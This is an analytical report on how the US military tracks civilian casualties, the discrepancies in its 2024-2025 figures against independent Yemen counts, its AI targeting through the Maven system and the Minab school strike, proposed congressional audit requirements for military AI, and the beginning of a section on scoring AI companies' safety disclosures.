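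If there is a match, the commander can order a full assessment by people who must not have taken part in the incident. The assessors review strike video, intelligence, planning data, news reports and material from outside groups, and they can interview witnesses. The commander then approves the findings, sends them back, gives the case to another unit or orders a formal investigation, for example into possible misconduct. The Pentagon's description of this process applies the independence rule to the assessors, but not to the commander who approves their work.

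When a military finds that it has harmed civilians, it may acknowledge the harm, provide medical care or make a condolence payment. The Pentagon calls these payments *ex gratia* because no law requires them. The assessment should also identify the cause so that the military can avoid repeating it. In February 2024, an accident connected with a US weapons range in Syria killed one child and injured two others, and the assessors recommended a fence around the range. If the fence was built, this is a small example of tracking working as intended.

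### The "more likely than not" test

Assessors decide whether US operations "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. The Pentagon's explanation sets a slightly lower threshold than that phrase suggests. An incident counts if there is reason to believe that a US operation harmed civilians and the other evidence does not give greater reason to doubt it. Evenly balanced evidence should therefore lead to an acknowledgement.

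The test still produces misleading totals when evidence is weak. Suppose a cell assesses ten unrelated reports of two deaths each and thinks each report has a 40% chance of being true. It will acknowledge no deaths, although its own estimates imply about eight (10 × 2 × 0.4). If it thinks each report has a 60% chance, it will acknowledge all 20 deaths, although the best estimate is 12. A published range would show this uncertainty, which is one reason the Joint Staff's 2018 review and RAND recommended ranges.

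The first error is probably more common for strikes in places the military does not control, because assessors there often lack the evidence to get past 50%. The test also applies to whether an incident caused any casualties. The Pentagon's description includes no rule for choosing a death toll when sources disagree.

### Whether tracking reduced harm in Afghanistan

International forces in Afghanistan caused 828 civilian deaths in 2008, or 39% of that year's total, according to an article in War on the Rocks. By 2012 their share was 9%. The foreword to a 2016 Open Society Foundations report that Reid co-wrote attributes the fall to ISAF's reforms and names leadership, training, and data analysis and feedback as the most important factors. Its writer had served four combat tours in Afghanistan and worked on the reforms, so he was well informed but not neutral.

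The share fell partly because the insurgents killed more people, but that cannot explain the whole change. For 828 deaths to be only 9% of the total, 9,200 civilians would have had to die in a year. Clark (2014), in *Continuing Conflict Is Not Victory*, reports UN figures of 8,615 civilians killed or wounded in 2013, more than in the previous peak year, 2011. Deaths alone were never close to 9,200, so international forces must have been killing fewer civilians.

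It is harder to show that tracking was the reason ISAF harmed fewer civilians, because ISAF changed many things at once. General Stanley McChrystal, its commander from 2009, restricted air strikes, tightened the rules of engagement and built up the Afghan army. By 2013 the war was mostly between Afghans, and international forces caused only 3% of civilian casualties. Foreign troops who fight less will harm fewer civilians even without tracking.

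The most specific evidence concerns "escalation of force" incidents, in which soldiers fire at someone they think is a threat, often the driver of an approaching car. ISAF identified these incidents as a cause of civilian casualties and issued directives to help soldiers avoid having to shoot. Casualties from these incidents then fell by 50%, according to an analysis by Bohannon (2011) that Shortland and colleagues cite. This fits how tracking should work, because casualties fell in the kind of incident the directives addressed. However, the analysis compares casualties before and after the directives, without comparing them to those of a similar force that didn't receive the directives.

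Shortland and colleagues analyzed the cell's own data for 2010 to 2013 in more detail, after ISAF had released it through the journal *Science*. They counted casualties and "events" (operations that killed or injured at least one civilian), and compared tactics and ISAF's six regional commands. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's summary of their paper, *Recounting the Dead*, casualties fell overall but not consistently across regions or tactics. Close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops, caused the largest share of civilian deaths, and air power did not become less lethal.

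That result doesn't necessarily contradict earlier research, which the study also cites, that found casualties from air attacks had fallen since 2010. If lethality means casualties per harmful event, it can stay the same while harmful events become rarer. For example, ten air strikes that each harm four civilians cause half as many casualties as 20 such strikes, but are equally lethal by this measure. The data also leave out operations that harmed nobody, so they can't be used to estimate the chance that an air strike would harm civilians. They begin two years after ISAF created the cell, too late to compare with the period before tracking.

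Commanders used this kind of analysis. Researchers for *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, a US military study, visited Afghanistan twice in spring 2010. ISAF's incoming commander, General David Petraeus, wrote that he had found the work valuable. In his own tactical directive, he called for reducing civilian deaths to "an absolute minimum" but also stressed the duty to protect ISAF troops. One military scholar thought the directive restored some of the firepower that McChrystal had restricted. A commander can learn from tracking which tactics kill civilians, but he still has to decide how much risk his troops should accept to prevent those deaths.

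The Afghan evidence makes it plausible that tracking helped reduce harm when senior commanders turned its findings into orders. But no study has separated the effect of tracking from the effects of the new orders, the extra training and changes in the war.

### The reports for 2024 and 2025

Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) notes that few other militaries publish anything like the Section 1057 report. The Section 1057 report functions as a transparency report, in which an organisation regularly publishes figures about its own conduct. Readers can check whether the figures add up, whether unfinished cases reappear the next year and whether outside evidence supports them.

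For 2024, the Department of War reported two civilians killed and two injured. An air strike in Al Qaim, Iraq, killed one man, and an accident connected with a weapons range caused the other three casualties. Central Command rejected four other reports and was still assessing eight from Yemen.

The 2025 toll of 153 killed and 243 injured came from three strikes. On 1 February 2026, almost nine months after the bombing campaign in Yemen ended, Central Command still had the other 15 incidents open. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) refers to 18 cases because it includes three that Africa Command had open in Somalia.

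The 2025 report contradicts itself about the strike on a migrant detention centre in Saada on 28 April 2025. The table has 68 people killed and 47 injured, but the paragraph below it reverses the two numbers. The totals show which is right:

| Strike in 2025 | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 25 |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | 171 |
| Saada, 28 April (table) | 68 | 47 |
| **Total using the table** | **153** | **243** |
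| Total using the paragraph | 132 | 264 |

Only the table fits the totals the Pentagon gave Congress. Airwars also counted 68 killed, and between 47 and 65 injured. The paragraph probably swaps the killed and injured figures by mistake, but anyone who relied on it would undercount the deaths by 21.

There are other signs of careless editing. According to the introduction, the report updates earlier reports on 2018 and 2023, but both updated incidents are from 2018. The line stating the report's cost, about $2,450, is dated 4 April 2025, before any of the three Yemen strikes. The same line and date appear in the previous year's report, so the line seems to have been copied. None of this changes the casualty figures.

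The 2025 report does not show what happened to the eight Yemen cases left over from 2024. They may be among the 15 open incidents, or Central Command may have closed them. The report also omits the number of rejected Yemen reports, so readers cannot tell what share of allegations Central Command accepted. Africa Command's cases are easier to follow. It reviewed seven reports in 2024 and closed five, and the next year's report includes two carried over.

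In both years the Pentagon stated, in the same sentence with only the year changed, that all its operations had followed the best practices in a 2016 executive order on protecting civilians. Neither report includes evidence for this claim. The 2025 report also omits the cuts to civilian harm staff, although the inspector general had described them publicly three months earlier.

The updates at least show that the Pentagon can still acknowledge civilian casualties years after an operation. It acknowledged for the first time that an operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, in January 2018 had killed eight civilians and injured 14. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) lists these casualties and the additional death at El Burr separately from the 2025 toll, as nine deaths and 14 injuries. The deaths in the report add up to 162, but only 153 of those people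 died in 2025.

### Independent counts of the same strikes

For the three strikes that the Pentagon acknowledged, its figures are close to those of Airwars, which had referred all three cases to the military:

| Strike | Killed: Pentagon | Killed: Airwars | Injured: Pentagon | Injured: Airwars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanaa | 5 | 3–4 at first, later 5 | 25 | Not compared |
| Ras Isa port | 80 | 84–90 | 171 | 150–171 |
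| Saada | 68 | 68 | 47 | 47–65 |

Airwars (2025) identified 84 of the dead at Ras Isa by name, using tributes and testimony that relatives, friends and colleagues had posted online. Most of the 84 worked at the port. Researchers had to decide whether two similar names belonged to one man, and whether a photograph showed a third child from a family that had lost two. They included such uncertain cases only in the upper casualty figure. Airwars (2025) graded the evidence "fair", meaning that at least two credible sources had reported the harm and that US action nearby was likely or confirmed.

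The official and outside figures are not fully independent, so their similarity is less reassuring than it would otherwise be. For all three strikes, the Pentagon used open-source reporting and its own intelligence and imagery, but it interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites. Its injury figure for Ras Isa matches the top of the Airwars range. Its Saada figures match those that the Houthi authorities, who run the area, gave soon after the strike: 115 detainees, of whom 68 died and 47 were injured. In October 2025 the Houthis revised this to 117 detainees, with 61 dead and 56 injured. The Pentagon may have had good reasons to prefer the earlier numbers, but it did not publish those reasons. If the Pentagon and Airwars both relied on the same early statement, their agreement doesn't make that statement more likely to be true.

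The counts differ much more for the whole campaign, Operation Rough Rider (15 March to 6 May 2025). *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), by the Yemeni organisation Mwatana for Human Rights, gives 208 civilians killed and 341 injured. Mwatana visited several strike sites and did 59 interviews for the study, which also covers earlier US strikes. The Yemen Data Project, which collects data on air raids, counted at least 238 deaths.

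| Source | Civilians killed in the campaign | Pentagon's 153 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Mwatana for Human Rights | 208 | 74% |
| Airwars | At least 224 | 68% |
| Yemen Data Project | At least 238 | 64% |

Almost all of the gap between the Pentagon's and Airwars' death counts comes from incidents the Pentagon has not acknowledged. Airwars' minimum count is 71 deaths higher for the whole campaign, but only a few deaths higher for the three acknowledged strikes. Airwars found at least 30 incidents in which civilians died, while the Pentagon had acknowledged three and had 15 still open. At least 12 incidents therefore seem to be missing from the Pentagon's report, unless Central Command had rejected them or groups strikes into incidents differently.

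The independent counts have weaknesses too. Much early information about the strikes came from Al-Masirah, a Houthi-affiliated television channel. Outside researchers cannot see US intelligence about who was at a target, and they may have counted some fighters as civilians. Still, three groups using different methods reached totals within 30 deaths of each other, all well above the official total.

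### Why the totals differ

The simplest reason is that many assessments are unfinished. Airwars had documented the Yemen incidents by June 2025, but Central Command had not assessed half of them by the following February. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) quotes an official who expected the backlog to last for years because the staff cuts had left Central Command with one person for civilian harm work. Cancelling the department-wide data platform probably made the backlog worse.

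Lack of access is another reason. The Pentagon said its assessors had not interviewed witnesses or visited sites in Yemen because the area was contested. That is a reasonable explanation for not sending American troops to sites in Houthi territory, but Mwatana reached survivors and relatives, and assessors could ask such groups to put them in touch with witnesses. The Pentagon did use interviews and site visits for the 2018 case in Al Baghdadi, and was able to acknowledge casualties it had missed for eight years. The "more likely than not" test makes this gap worse, because the evidence from a small strike with little video and no interviews may never meet it.

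The rules also leave out some deaths. The report covers only harm from weapons that US forces operated, so it excludes a partner's strike even if American intelligence made the strike possible. The secrecy of some operations may also have affected Central Command's earlier record in Yemen. Airwars' *Eroding Transparency* (2020) found at least 86 likely civilian deaths from US action there during Trump's first term, but Central Command had told Congress that it knew of no civilian harm. Of those deaths, 23 came from apparent undeclared actions, some possibly by the CIA, which could explain why Central Command did not report some of them. The other 63 came from operations that the military had confirmed, so CIA involvement could not explain why they went unreported.

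The definition of a civilian matters most for the boat strikes. From September 2025, US forces attacked boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the administration said belonged to "narcoterrorists". The Intercept counted more than 120 people killed by the end of the year. Southern Command, which runs US operations in the region, assessed that none of the strikes had caused civilian casualties. The Pentagon does not count people as civilian casualties if they have lost civilian protection by taking part in hostilities. For this region, it refers readers to its law of war manual on the difference between civilians and combatants.

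The dispute here is over whether the people killed were civilians, not how many died. Human Rights Watch regards the strikes, which had killed at least 221 people by August 2026, as extrajudicial executions. On that view, smuggling drugs does not make someone a combatant, and adding the 2025 victims would raise that year's total from 153 to more than 273. Better tracking could establish who was on the boats, though it cannot settle the legal question. The Intercept reported that a senior officer told Congress in a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first strike may have been victims of human trafficking. Any trafficking victims would be civilians even if the administration were right about everyone else.

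### What a rising count means

An official count can rise while harm falls, because it also depends on how hard the military looks for civilian casualties. Suppose a force kills 100 civilians one year and acknowledges 20 of them. The next year it kills 50 but acknowledges 40, because it has hired more assessors. The official count has doubled even though the force killed half as many people, so a commander who judged it only by that count would punish it despite the improvement.

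The rise from two acknowledged deaths in 2024 to 153 in 2025 mostly reflects more harm. Mwatana, an outside group that used the same methods throughout, counted five civilian deaths from US operations in Yemen between December 2023 and January 2025, then 208 in the seven weeks of Rough Rider.

Some of the rise may also come from better counting. Central Command had acknowledged none of the earlier Yemen deaths by February 2025, but it later acknowledged about two-thirds of the deaths Airwars recorded in Rough Rider. The improvement looks much smaller by incident, because Central Command acknowledged only three of at least 30. Two of those, the strikes on the port and the detention centre, account for 148 of the 153 deaths it acknowledged. Journalists and aid workers had covered both strikes heavily, and Central Command had announced the port attack, so the figures don't show that it had become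 good at finding smaller cases.

Comparing a quiet year with a busy one by deaths per strike requires an agreed count of strikes. The Yemen Data Project counted 339 US strikes in the campaign, while Airwars cites a figure of more than 1,000 strikes on Houthi targets. The Pentagon's 153 deaths come to 45 per 100 strikes using the lower count and at most 15 using the higher one. Either count could be useful if the Pentagon used it consistently from year to year, but the Section 1057 report doesn't include a count of strikes.

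The problem will be larger in the report for 2026, which will cover the war with Iran. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" used so far. It concerned the strike on a school in Minab. Airwars had recorded reports of civilian harm every day from the start of the war on 28 February until the first ceasefire on 8 April. If one person has to assess all those reports, the official count could stay low for years, then jump without any new deaths when the Pentagon finishes old cases. To tell whether the count reflects recent deaths or the pace of assessments, Congress would need the number of reports received, closed and rejected, and the dates of each strike and decision.

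### Dutch and British records

The Netherlands has become more open about civilian harm. In June 2015 a Dutch air strike on an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, set off a huge explosion that killed dozens of civilians, but the government did not publicly accept responsibility until 2019. In March 2025 the Dutch defence ministry published the results of what Airwars called the largest assessment so far of civilian harm allegations from the war against Islamic State. A military can evidently review strikes years later if its government wants it to, though the delay makes witnesses and evidence harder to find.

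Airwars' *New analysis reveals extent of US erosion of civilian protection commitments* reports that the Netherlands made major improvements in policy and practice during 2025. Its findings come from the Civilian Protection Monitor, which assesses countries using hundreds of public documents. The same analysts rated Britain "Uncommitted" to reducing harm from its own operations. The group behind these ratings campaigns for better civilian protection, and the ratings rely on what governments publish, so they are better evidence of openness than of how many civilians a country's forces kill.

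Britain's own count of civilian deaths is hard to believe. The government admitted killing one civilian in eight years of war against Islamic State, and in 2023 Airwars and *The Guardian* published an investigation into unacknowledged harm from British strikes. An earlier British system, based on the army's medical records, had a more basic flaw. According to *Civilian Battle Damage Assessment Ratios*, the records covered civilians whom army medics had treated, and the medical system did not monitor deaths. A civilian who died where a bomb fell would therefore not have been recorded.

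## Observing how militaries use AI in targeting

The Pentagon's promises about AI mostly concern how analysts and commanders choose targets before a strike. Almost all of that work is secret, and casualty records start only after the strike. Officials have nevertheless disclosed a good deal since the war with Iran began in February 2026, usually to show Congress or a court how useful the technology is. These disclosures give outsiders a fair idea of how fast US forces strike, but reveal very little about how carefully people check the software's suggestions.

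### What the Pentagon promised

The Pentagon adopted its five ethical principles for AI on 24 February 2020. Each implies something a checker could look for, although the principles do not oblige anyone to publish it:

| Principle | What it requires | What a checker could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI | A named person behind each decision |
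| Equitable | Developers take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Error rates for different groups and places |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are auditable | Design documents and logs of use |
| Reliable | Each system has defined uses, with testing for those uses throughout its life | Test results that match the actual use |
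| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off | Records of faults and shutdowns |

In June 2022 a Pentagon working council produced the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway to put the principles into practice. It assigns tasks to particular offices in areas such as governance, acquisition and the workforce, so an inspector could check each one, as the inspector general did with the CHMR Action Plan.

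The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. The directive mostly leaves out software that recommends targets for people to approve, the kind of AI that US forces are known to have used in Iran. Tan (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the term "autonomous weapon" has no agreed meaning.

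Admiral Cooper of Central Command made the simplest promise on 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he wrote on X, as quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This promise is hard to break, because a person who approves a target after a one-second glance has still made the final decision.

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that changed what the Pentagon means by "responsible AI". Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy treats responsible AI and ethical considerations as "blockers" to remove. It also bans models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objective answers. Mark Dalton, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, asked what objectivity would mean when a model recommends targeting priorities. According to Inkstick, the Pentagon accepts "the risks of imperfect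 alignment" under the strategy because it considers them smaller than the risks of moving too slowly. Senior leaders get monthly reports on the strategy's main projects.

The Pentagon does not appear to have withdrawn the 2020 principles or the 2022 pathway. The directive is still in force, and Defense One (2026) reported in March that policy still required people to select all targets. But staff now have instructions to put speed first, and their leaders track progress on AI projects every month.

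The Pentagon has also removed a possible outside check on its use of AI. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reported the Pentagon's announcement that companies including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. Anthropic had wanted narrower terms. A contract that allows any lawful use gives the company no promise to enforce beyond compliance with the law.

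### What outsiders can see of Maven

The Pentagon's main AI targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built largely by the data company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 project to find objects of interest in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. The fullest public account of how it works is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

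Maven puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user picks one, compares the aircraft or weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users ask questions about the data in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Because so much of this work now happens in one program, Maven's logs probably contain much of what an auditor would want.

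Hearings have produced mostly general statements. Hegseth told senators in April that AI helps with "targeting cycles, you name it" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was more specific in May. He told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets and cut "targeting timelines from days into seconds" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting had fallen "from weeks to hours". The two time figures may refer to different steps, but he defined neither step. He gave no error rate and did not mention civilian harm.

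Stanley disclosed more in a sworn declaration filed in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued over air pollution from gas turbines in Mississippi that power xAI's data centres, and on 15 June the Justice Department filed the declaration in support of its request to dismiss the case. According to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Stanley stated that US forces using Maven had fired more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets "within 96 hours", and praised the efficiency that xAI's Grok model had made possible.

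A sworn figure deserves more weight than a press release, because whoever gives it can be penalised for lying. But the government was trying to keep the turbines running, which gave Stanley a reason to stress Grok's importance. He also did not explain what Grok did in combat. C4ISRNET (2026), a defence news site, took the 96 hours to be the first four days of the war, but the declaration's published wording does not specify which 96 hours it means. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language tools until the spring, which makes Grok's share of the work even harder to judge.

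CSIS also reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as were possible before the system existed. The published figures are fairly consistent. If Stanley's 96-hour figure covers the first four days, US forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and about 333 a day over the next three. His 13,000 targets, spread over the 40 days to the ceasefire, average 325 a day.

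There is much less public evidence about accuracy. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Those results are out of date, since CSIS describes dramatic improvements in Maven since its 2023–2024 exercises, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published newer accuracy figures. The tests also measured only whether the software recognised an object, and software can correctly outline a building but fail to detect that it is now a school.

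Congress may not know much more than the public. In March, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that he did not have enough detail to know whether a person always approved a strike (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*). "I'm not looking for detail like that," he said. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the same committee, was confident that a person always approved strikes. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted classified briefings. At a hearing in September, witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

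### Minutes per target

The most staff time each target could have received during the campaign can be calculated from the strike figures and the number of people checking targets. The Pentagon has not published that number, so the table below uses assumed ones. Twenty people is the size of an Army targeting cell that used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to CSIS, that cell matched the performance of one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The calculation assumes that each person works 12 hours a day and only checks targets.

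| Assumed staff | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 2,000 targets in 96 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One desk, staffed day and night | 1.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 20 people | 14 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 200 people | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 2,000 people | 24 hours | 48 hours |

For 20 people on the first day, the calculation is 20 × 12 × 60 ÷ 1,000, or 14.4 minutes of staff time per target. If two people have to check every target, each person has about seven minutes per target. If the team also rejects one suggestion for every one it approves, and rejections take just as long, each person has less than four minutes per suggestion. The top row represents a bottleneck, such as a single office that has to approve every strike.

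Fourteen minutes could be more time for analysis than it sounds. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, an analyst would have had to work eight hours to get 14.4 minutes of analysis done. Cukor is hardly a neutral judge of his own project, but software that collects the data can leave people more time to think, provided that commanders don't use all the time saved to strike more targets.

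The arithmetic cannot prove that anyone skipped a check. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war and could have spent days on some of them. The totals may also count individual aim points, in which case one review might have covered many "targets". Stanley's figures work out at about one munition per target, whereas a large base would normally need several. An average also doesn't distinguish an isolated radar from a building in a town.

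The laws of war require attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and what is feasible depends partly on how much time they have. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military that chooses a faster method cannot use the resulting lack of time as an excuse. If that is right, the Pentagon's staffing numbers would be important evidence, because the Pentagon chose both the pace of the campaign and the number of people checking targets.

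### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Turse reports that it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. NOTUS, citing local authorities, reported more than 170 dead, most of them students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) also gives a toll of more than 170, possibly from the same local count. US officials told *The New York Times* that an investigation had found the United States responsible.

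The Pentagon's preliminary findings, as Defense One summarised them from the *Times*, suggest that the school was targeted because of outdated information. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian military base. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, so the information would have been out of date by about a decade or more. According to later reporting cited by Just Security, commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. The Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation when Just Security's article appeared in July.

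No public finding attributes the strike to an AI error. Defense One inferred that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step. Global Security Review considered AI an unlikely cause, blamed flawed intelligence and pointed out that people had reviewed the target using satellite imagery. Both could be partly right, because an old record can mislead analysts even without AI, and a fast process gives them less chance to notice the error. But if commanders did bypass warnings, someone had already noticed the problem, and the most serious failure was the decision to strike anyway.

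To settle the matter, investigators would have to find out whether Maven used the old record, when an analyst last looked closely at the site, and who received the warnings. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre cannot investigate major incidents such as Minab.

### An AI assistant for casualty assessments

The centre has turned to AI for casualty assessments, developing its assistant as its staff shrank. Software is well suited to some of this work, such as matching allegations to strike records and reading through local news and social media. The backlog could last for years, so it makes sense to automate some of the searching. But an assistant cannot match an allegation to a strike that nobody recorded, and the Pentagon scrapped the database that would have kept the records in a single format. If the assistant learns from past decisions,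 it may dismiss the kinds of cases that commands wrongly dismissed before. And if it relies on the same outdated map as the targeting software, it could repeat the mistake that caused the strike.

The centre could test for this by running the assistant on closed cases. One of them should be the 2018 operation in Al Baghdadi, where the Pentagon took eight years to acknowledge the deaths. The most useful measure would be how often the assistant dismissed a report of a real casualty. The number of files closed per month would be a poor measure of success, because the quickest way to close a file is to reject the allegation.

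### Whether AI could reduce civilian harm

AI could also help before a strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes one method that Palantir's engineers demonstrated. An operator runs a "collateral concern check", which searches within a chosen distance of the target for places such as schools, hospitals and homes. The search always includes the No Strike List, a worldwide list of civilian sites, and commanders can add other sources, such as phone locations or material from aid groups. Another tool scans images and documents for signs of civilians, and the user confirms or rejects each finding.

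Official reviews of US strikes repeatedly found that commanders knew too little about the people near a target, and these tools address that weakness. But they depend heavily on the distance, extra data and number of checks that users choose. The No Strike List can be out of date, and the search cannot find a school that isn't in any of its sources. The users' choices would at least be easy to audit, because an inspector who had the settings could see whether a command ran the check, how far it searched and how old the data were.

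Lauren Spink of CIVIC thinks AI could improve militaries' record on civilian casualties, for example by predicting how a weapon would damage a water or power system. She also sees a tension between AI's speed and the time needed to understand who is near a target. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favoured using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data faster than people can.

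David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, welcomes the tools but does not think counterinsurgency targeting procedures suit a major war. Planners in the campaign against Islamic State told him in 2015 that approval for a target could take more than 45 days. He expects a war with China would involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, many of them far from civilians, such as an invasion fleet or a general in a deep bunker. He also believes restraint can cause deaths. He says strict rules in Afghanistan led US forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar.

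Deptula is right that a four-star general cannot personally approve 10,000 strikes a day, but searching for nearby civilians is separate from a slow approval process. An automated search is most valuable when there are too many targets for people to research by hand. In the Iran war, the school in Minab stood beside a military base, which weakens his assumption about where the targets will be. A Pentagon official told the magazine that relying on speed puts civilians at much higher risk, and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course.

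### Israel's policy and practice

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have made much the same promise as Admiral Cooper, saying that human analysts make the final decisions on targets and that their decisions comply with the law of armed conflict.

Accounts of the war in Gaza suggest that this promise can mean little. A *Washington Post* investigation, summarised in Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that the IDF used AI to generate new targets after using up a list compiled over years. The IDF also reportedly raised the number of civilians it would accept killing in an attack on a high-level Hamas operative from one to 15. Just Security cites reports that operators of an Israeli targeting system called Lavender often treated its recommendations as if they were human decisions. Human Rights Watch documented four digital tools, some using AI, that relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

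None of this strictly contradicts the IDF's stated policy. An analyst who accepts almost every suggestion still makes the final call, and people set the limit of 15. But raising the limit multiplies the number of civilian deaths permitted when targets are found faster. An extra 100 targets could bring up to 100 permitted civilian deaths with a limit of one per attack, and up to 1,500 with a limit of 15. It is harder to establish whether the reported practice was typical, because most of the evidence comes from journalists' sources and outside researchers. Records of how long analysts spent on each target, and how often they rejected one, would be much better evidence.

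### The records an auditor would need

An auditor checking human control would want a file on every target showing the data used to select it and their dates, what the software suggested, which checks staff ran, what they changed, and who approved the strike and when. The auditor could then calculate how often staff reject the software's suggestions. If they approve 999 out of every 1,000, the software may be excellent, or staff may not really be checking. The auditor could find out which by planting known mistakes in an exercise and counting how many the staff catch.

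Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require much of this. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would make the Pentagon keep records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail to review compliance afterwards. It would require a named commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. It would also require the Pentagon to follow the 2020 principles and 2022 pathway as they stood on 1 January 2025, and to give 30 days' public notice of any revision. The bill applies to "weapon systems" that use AI to recommend or prioritise targets, so the Pentagon might argue that it doesn't cover Maven, which is software.

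Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's would ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, from conducting certain surveillance of people in the United States, and from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The defence secretary could waive the lethal-force ban in extraordinary circumstances if the system's error rate was no higher than a trained person's, so the Pentagon would have to measure both error rates.

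The Senate's version of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 borrows from several of these. It would require realistic testing, training in questioning and overriding AI outputs, and a repository of AI failures. It includes Slotkin's three bans but drops the waiver. The House version would extend directive 3000.09 to AI that helps with planning and target development and require rules on auditability and traceability. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

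Just Security found that most of the Senate proposals focus on technical failures and that few specifically require reports of civilian harm. This is a serious gap because a repository of AI failures might never include a strike like the one in Minab if Maven worked as intended and an old record misled everyone who used it.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the Senate committee's approval in July. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reported that by 15 October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's was still at the committee stage. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The two chambers must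 agree on a single text before it can go to the president, and they usually vote on it in December or January.

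## Scoring AI companies on what they publish

AI companies publish far more about their safety work than armed forces publish about how they choose targets. Anyone can read a company's system cards, safety framework, security policies and research papers and score them against a rubric, which is a list of questions. This method is cheap, doesn't need the companies' permission and can cover many companies at once. Its main weakness is that the companies write most of the evidence themselves.

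### From eight commitments to 30 indicators

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. Seven companies signed first, eight more signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The eight commitments cover red-teaming, information sharing, security of model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

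The commitments don't define what would count as keeping them, so the researchers turned 30 short excerpts from the text into yes-or-no indicators. On each indicator, a company got one point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and zero otherwise. Scoring 16 companies required 480 decisions.

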